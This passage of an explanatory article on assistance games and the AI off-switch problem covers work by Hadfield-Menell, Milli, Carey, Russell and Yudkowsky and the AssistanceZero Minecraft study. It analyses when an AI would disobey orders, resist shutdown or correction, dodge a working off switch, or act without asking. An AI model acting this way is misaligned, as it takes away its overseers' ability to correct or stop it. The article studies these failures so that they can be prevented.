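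0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1

and dropping the idea is worth 0. If the assistant asks and Alice always decides correctly, the change goes ahead only when it is worth 4, so asking is worth 0.5 × 4, or 2. The assistant loses nothing when she refuses, because she refuses only changes that would be bad for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. This advantage depends on the human's decision carrying information about whether the action is good. A lightning strike that shuts the robot down is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so the robot has no such reason to accept it.

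People also make mistakes. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability p, asking is worth

0.5 × 4(1 − p) + 0.5 × (−6)p = 2 − 5p

which beats dropping the idea only while p is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Now suppose the assistant is wrongly certain that the change is worth +4. To it, acting seems to be worth 4 and asking only 4(1 − p), so if there is any chance that Alice errs, the assistant moves the dinner without asking and she loses 6. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes more generally that if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

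The assistant can stop asking before it is certain. Let q be the probability it assigns to the change being worth +4, and suppose Alice errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 10q − 6 and asking is worth 4.2q − 0.6, so the assistant acts without asking her once q exceeds about 93%.

Designers can't solve this by making the assistant as unsure as possible, because an assistant that stayed 50% sure of everything would ask Alice about every meal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

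### When disobedience pays

The same reasoning that leads a system to defer also leads it to disobey in some cases. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who sometimes gives mistaken orders. A robot with a correct model does best by inferring from the orders what the human wants and acting on that estimate. It outperforms a robot that obeys every order, unless the human never errs. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway.

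This advantage depends on the robot's model of what the human cares about. In simulations, robots whose models left out features the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose an assistant describes meals only by salt, sugar and calories. Alice orders a dish because her friend is having it, and it falls exactly halfway between two other dishes on all three measures. No weighting of those measures makes her dish the single best choice, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake and brings something else. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, which is the safer error.

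Milli and colleagues also tested a precaution. The robot obeyed the first ten orders regardless of its own judgement, and checked how many of them its model could explain. If the model explained too few, the robot went on obeying. This helped robots whose models were missing features and didn't make the others perform worse. Alice's assistant could use a similar trial period, though ten ordinary dinners might not reveal a feature that matters only on her birthday.

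*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes a system disregard orders to stop. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It rates the action above both the alternative and shutdown for either value of θ, so it attributes any order to stop to human error. If θ is 1, the human loses 50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Gains in the other cases are at most 2, so they can't make up for this loss.

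Carey then adds a fixed rule that the system must shut down on command, however it evaluates the command. The human can now ask for the safe alternative and shut down any system that refuses, which raises the average result to +0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works if it can, and the average then becomes negative again.

A developer might catch a crude mistake like a sign error in testing, but Carey's broader argument is harder to answer. People need an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed, so it should work even if the system's beliefs about them are wrong.

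### Fully updated deference

A system may also stop deferring because it has learned all it expects to learn. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, call this "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

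In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only by waiting for the human's decision, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. But Alice's assistant might find out from her messages how she feels about moving the dinner. If the messages settle the question, reading them and then acting is worth 2, whereas asking her is worth 2 − 5p. An assistant that expects to learn the answer this way has a reason to keep her from switching it off before it has done so.

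If what the system learns is true, Alice may be no worse off. The danger is that it learns everything it can and is still wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI considers only three theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. The answer removes the AI's remaining doubt without revealing that all three theories are wrong.

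Russell replied that this AI must have started by giving zero probability to almost everything people might want. A system that starts with a wide range of possibilities would narrow them gradually, and meanwhile act cautiously and ask permission. Russell also treats "do nothing and keep observing" as another action the system should propose to the human. If the system is certain that the human would allow this because it is harmless, nobody has much reason to object. Even if the true utility function is not among the possibilities the system considers, a close substitute might give people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

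Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The system can also foresee that point and protect itself against correction in advance. Yudkowsky thinks every learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from what people value. Even a system with a perfect rule would not accept correction, though it would not need any.

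Astral Codex Ten identifies the main question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. Research on misspecification supports Yudkowsky on this, since more data doesn't correct a false assumption. It also weakens Russell's reply about close substitutes, because a small error in the assumptions doesn't guarantee a small loss of utility. It doesn't show that the result would be as bad as a universe of paperclips, an outcome that almost everything people have ever said or done would count against. A plausible failure would be less obvious. For example, a system might give people's comfort too much weight and their independence too little, and treat each complaint as a lapse on the person's part.

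### If the person never stops changing

The standard game assumes that the person doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as "static", so what the robot learns about it never goes out of date. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that, in an efficient solution, the human might communicate θ at the start, after which both players could treat it as an ordinary reward function. The robot would then lose the doubt that made it defer almost as soon as the game began.

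If Alice's wishes keep changing, the assistant never finishes learning them. Suppose she confirms today that moving the dinner is worth +4, and each month there is a 5% chance that this changes permanently to −6. With no further evidence, the probability that the value is still +4 falls to 95% after one month and about 90% after two. The assistant should ask whenever this probability is below 93%, so it should act alone in the first month and check with her by the end of the second.

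This works only if the assistant expects change. An assistant that assumes fixed wishes will treat signs of change as noise and may grow more confident in the old answer. Change also doesn't make the assistant consider possibilities it left out from the start. The paperclip AI could check people's favourite colour every month and still make paperclips. And if the assistant can follow Alice's changes from her messages more accurately than she can report them, fresh doubt gives it no reason to ask her. Changing wishes can therefore postpone the problem of fully updated deference, perhaps indefinitely for some decisions, but they don't remove its cause.

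Mathematical results for changing preferences are recent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let θ take a new value in every round. The human sees θ and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward, but it never sees θ. If both follow suitable algorithms, their average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

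The preferences may follow any sequence, as long as it is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as Alice's do when months of eating burgers give her a taste for them. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover people whose preferences change because of the assistant's help.

Other research covers people who are still discovering what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes robots that could help such people learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds evidence that a system makes worse inferences about them when it assumes their behaviour is fixed. In most of the 2020 paper's tests, a system did well if it treated the person as a learner, even if it was wrong about the details of how they learned. An assistant can learn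 more about the tastes of someone who tries jazz for a month and gives it up than about those of someone who never tries it.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant, but an assistant often has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

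| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't tell her which code it has, she should approve only if she has the new version, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best plan the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

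If the assistant could tell Alice which code it has, she would approve only the matching pairs, for an average of 2, and it could always wait for her. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange only a little, can make the assistant defer less. So when an assistant asks Alice for a decision, it should also tell her the relevant information it has.

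### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

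With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It trains a neural network to predict the house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible plans, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

A simulated player needed 245 building actions alone but only 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved the player about four actions and built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it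 removed the rest.

A single correction changed the assistant's estimate of the whole wall, as the theory predicts. But each player's plan stayed the same throughout, and the study didn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that such an assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

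They suggest training chatbots in a similar way. RLHF usually rewards single responses, which discourages clarifying questions because a question seldom looks as helpful as an answer. If the reward instead depended on whether the user's task was complete at the end of the conversation, asking a good question early would increase the reward.

### Asking, expiry dates and editable profiles

Developers can use some of these ideas without solving an assistance game. The simplest is to have the assistant ask before it does anything consequential. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a cost for the question and another for the person's check. In its simplest case, asking is worthwhile when

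chance of a correction × (value of the correction − cost of checking) > cost of asking

Suppose that one time in ten Alice would stop the assistant from making a mistake that would lose her 6 units of value, and that checking loses her 1. The left side is 0.5, so the assistant should ask when the loss from the question is smaller than that. If the mistake would lose her only 0.6, checking isn't worthwhile. This fits Dey and colleagues' finding that people want an assistant to act on settled preferences and check uncertain ones.

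However, the assistant estimates the stakes using the same model that may be wrong. It would be safer to have a fixed list of actions that always need Alice's approval, such as spending above a limit, writing to other people in her name, or deleting anything she can't recover. Like Carey's shutdown rule, the list would still apply when the assistant was mistakenly confident.

Expiry dates keep an assistant from acting on certainty that is out of date. In the dinner example, the assistant's permission to act alone lasted between one and two months. If the monthly chance of change were 1%, it would last about seven months. A developer could set short dates for wishes tied to an event and long ones for an allergy. When an allergy's date passes, the assistant should ask Alice and keep following the rule until she answers. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, assistants often acted on expired preferences,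 which is a reason not to rely on an assistant to notice every expiry itself. The tests didn't measure how much fixed dates would help.

Alice can correct a written profile before the assistant acts on it, but the profile may leave out some of what the system assumes about her. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues found they could read estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of an open language model. They built a dashboard that displayed these estimates during a conversation and let the user change them. People who tried it said they felt more in control, and it helped them expose biased answers.

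Editing helps only if the assistant gives the edit enough authority. Suppose Alice's past orders favour "avoids fried food" by 1,000 to 1, and she deletes that line. If the assistant treats her deletion as ordinary evidence that is right nine times in ten, the odds fall only to about 111 to 1, and it goes on refusing her chips. The assistant should follow her edit until she changes it again, even when she is probably wrong according to the assistant's model.
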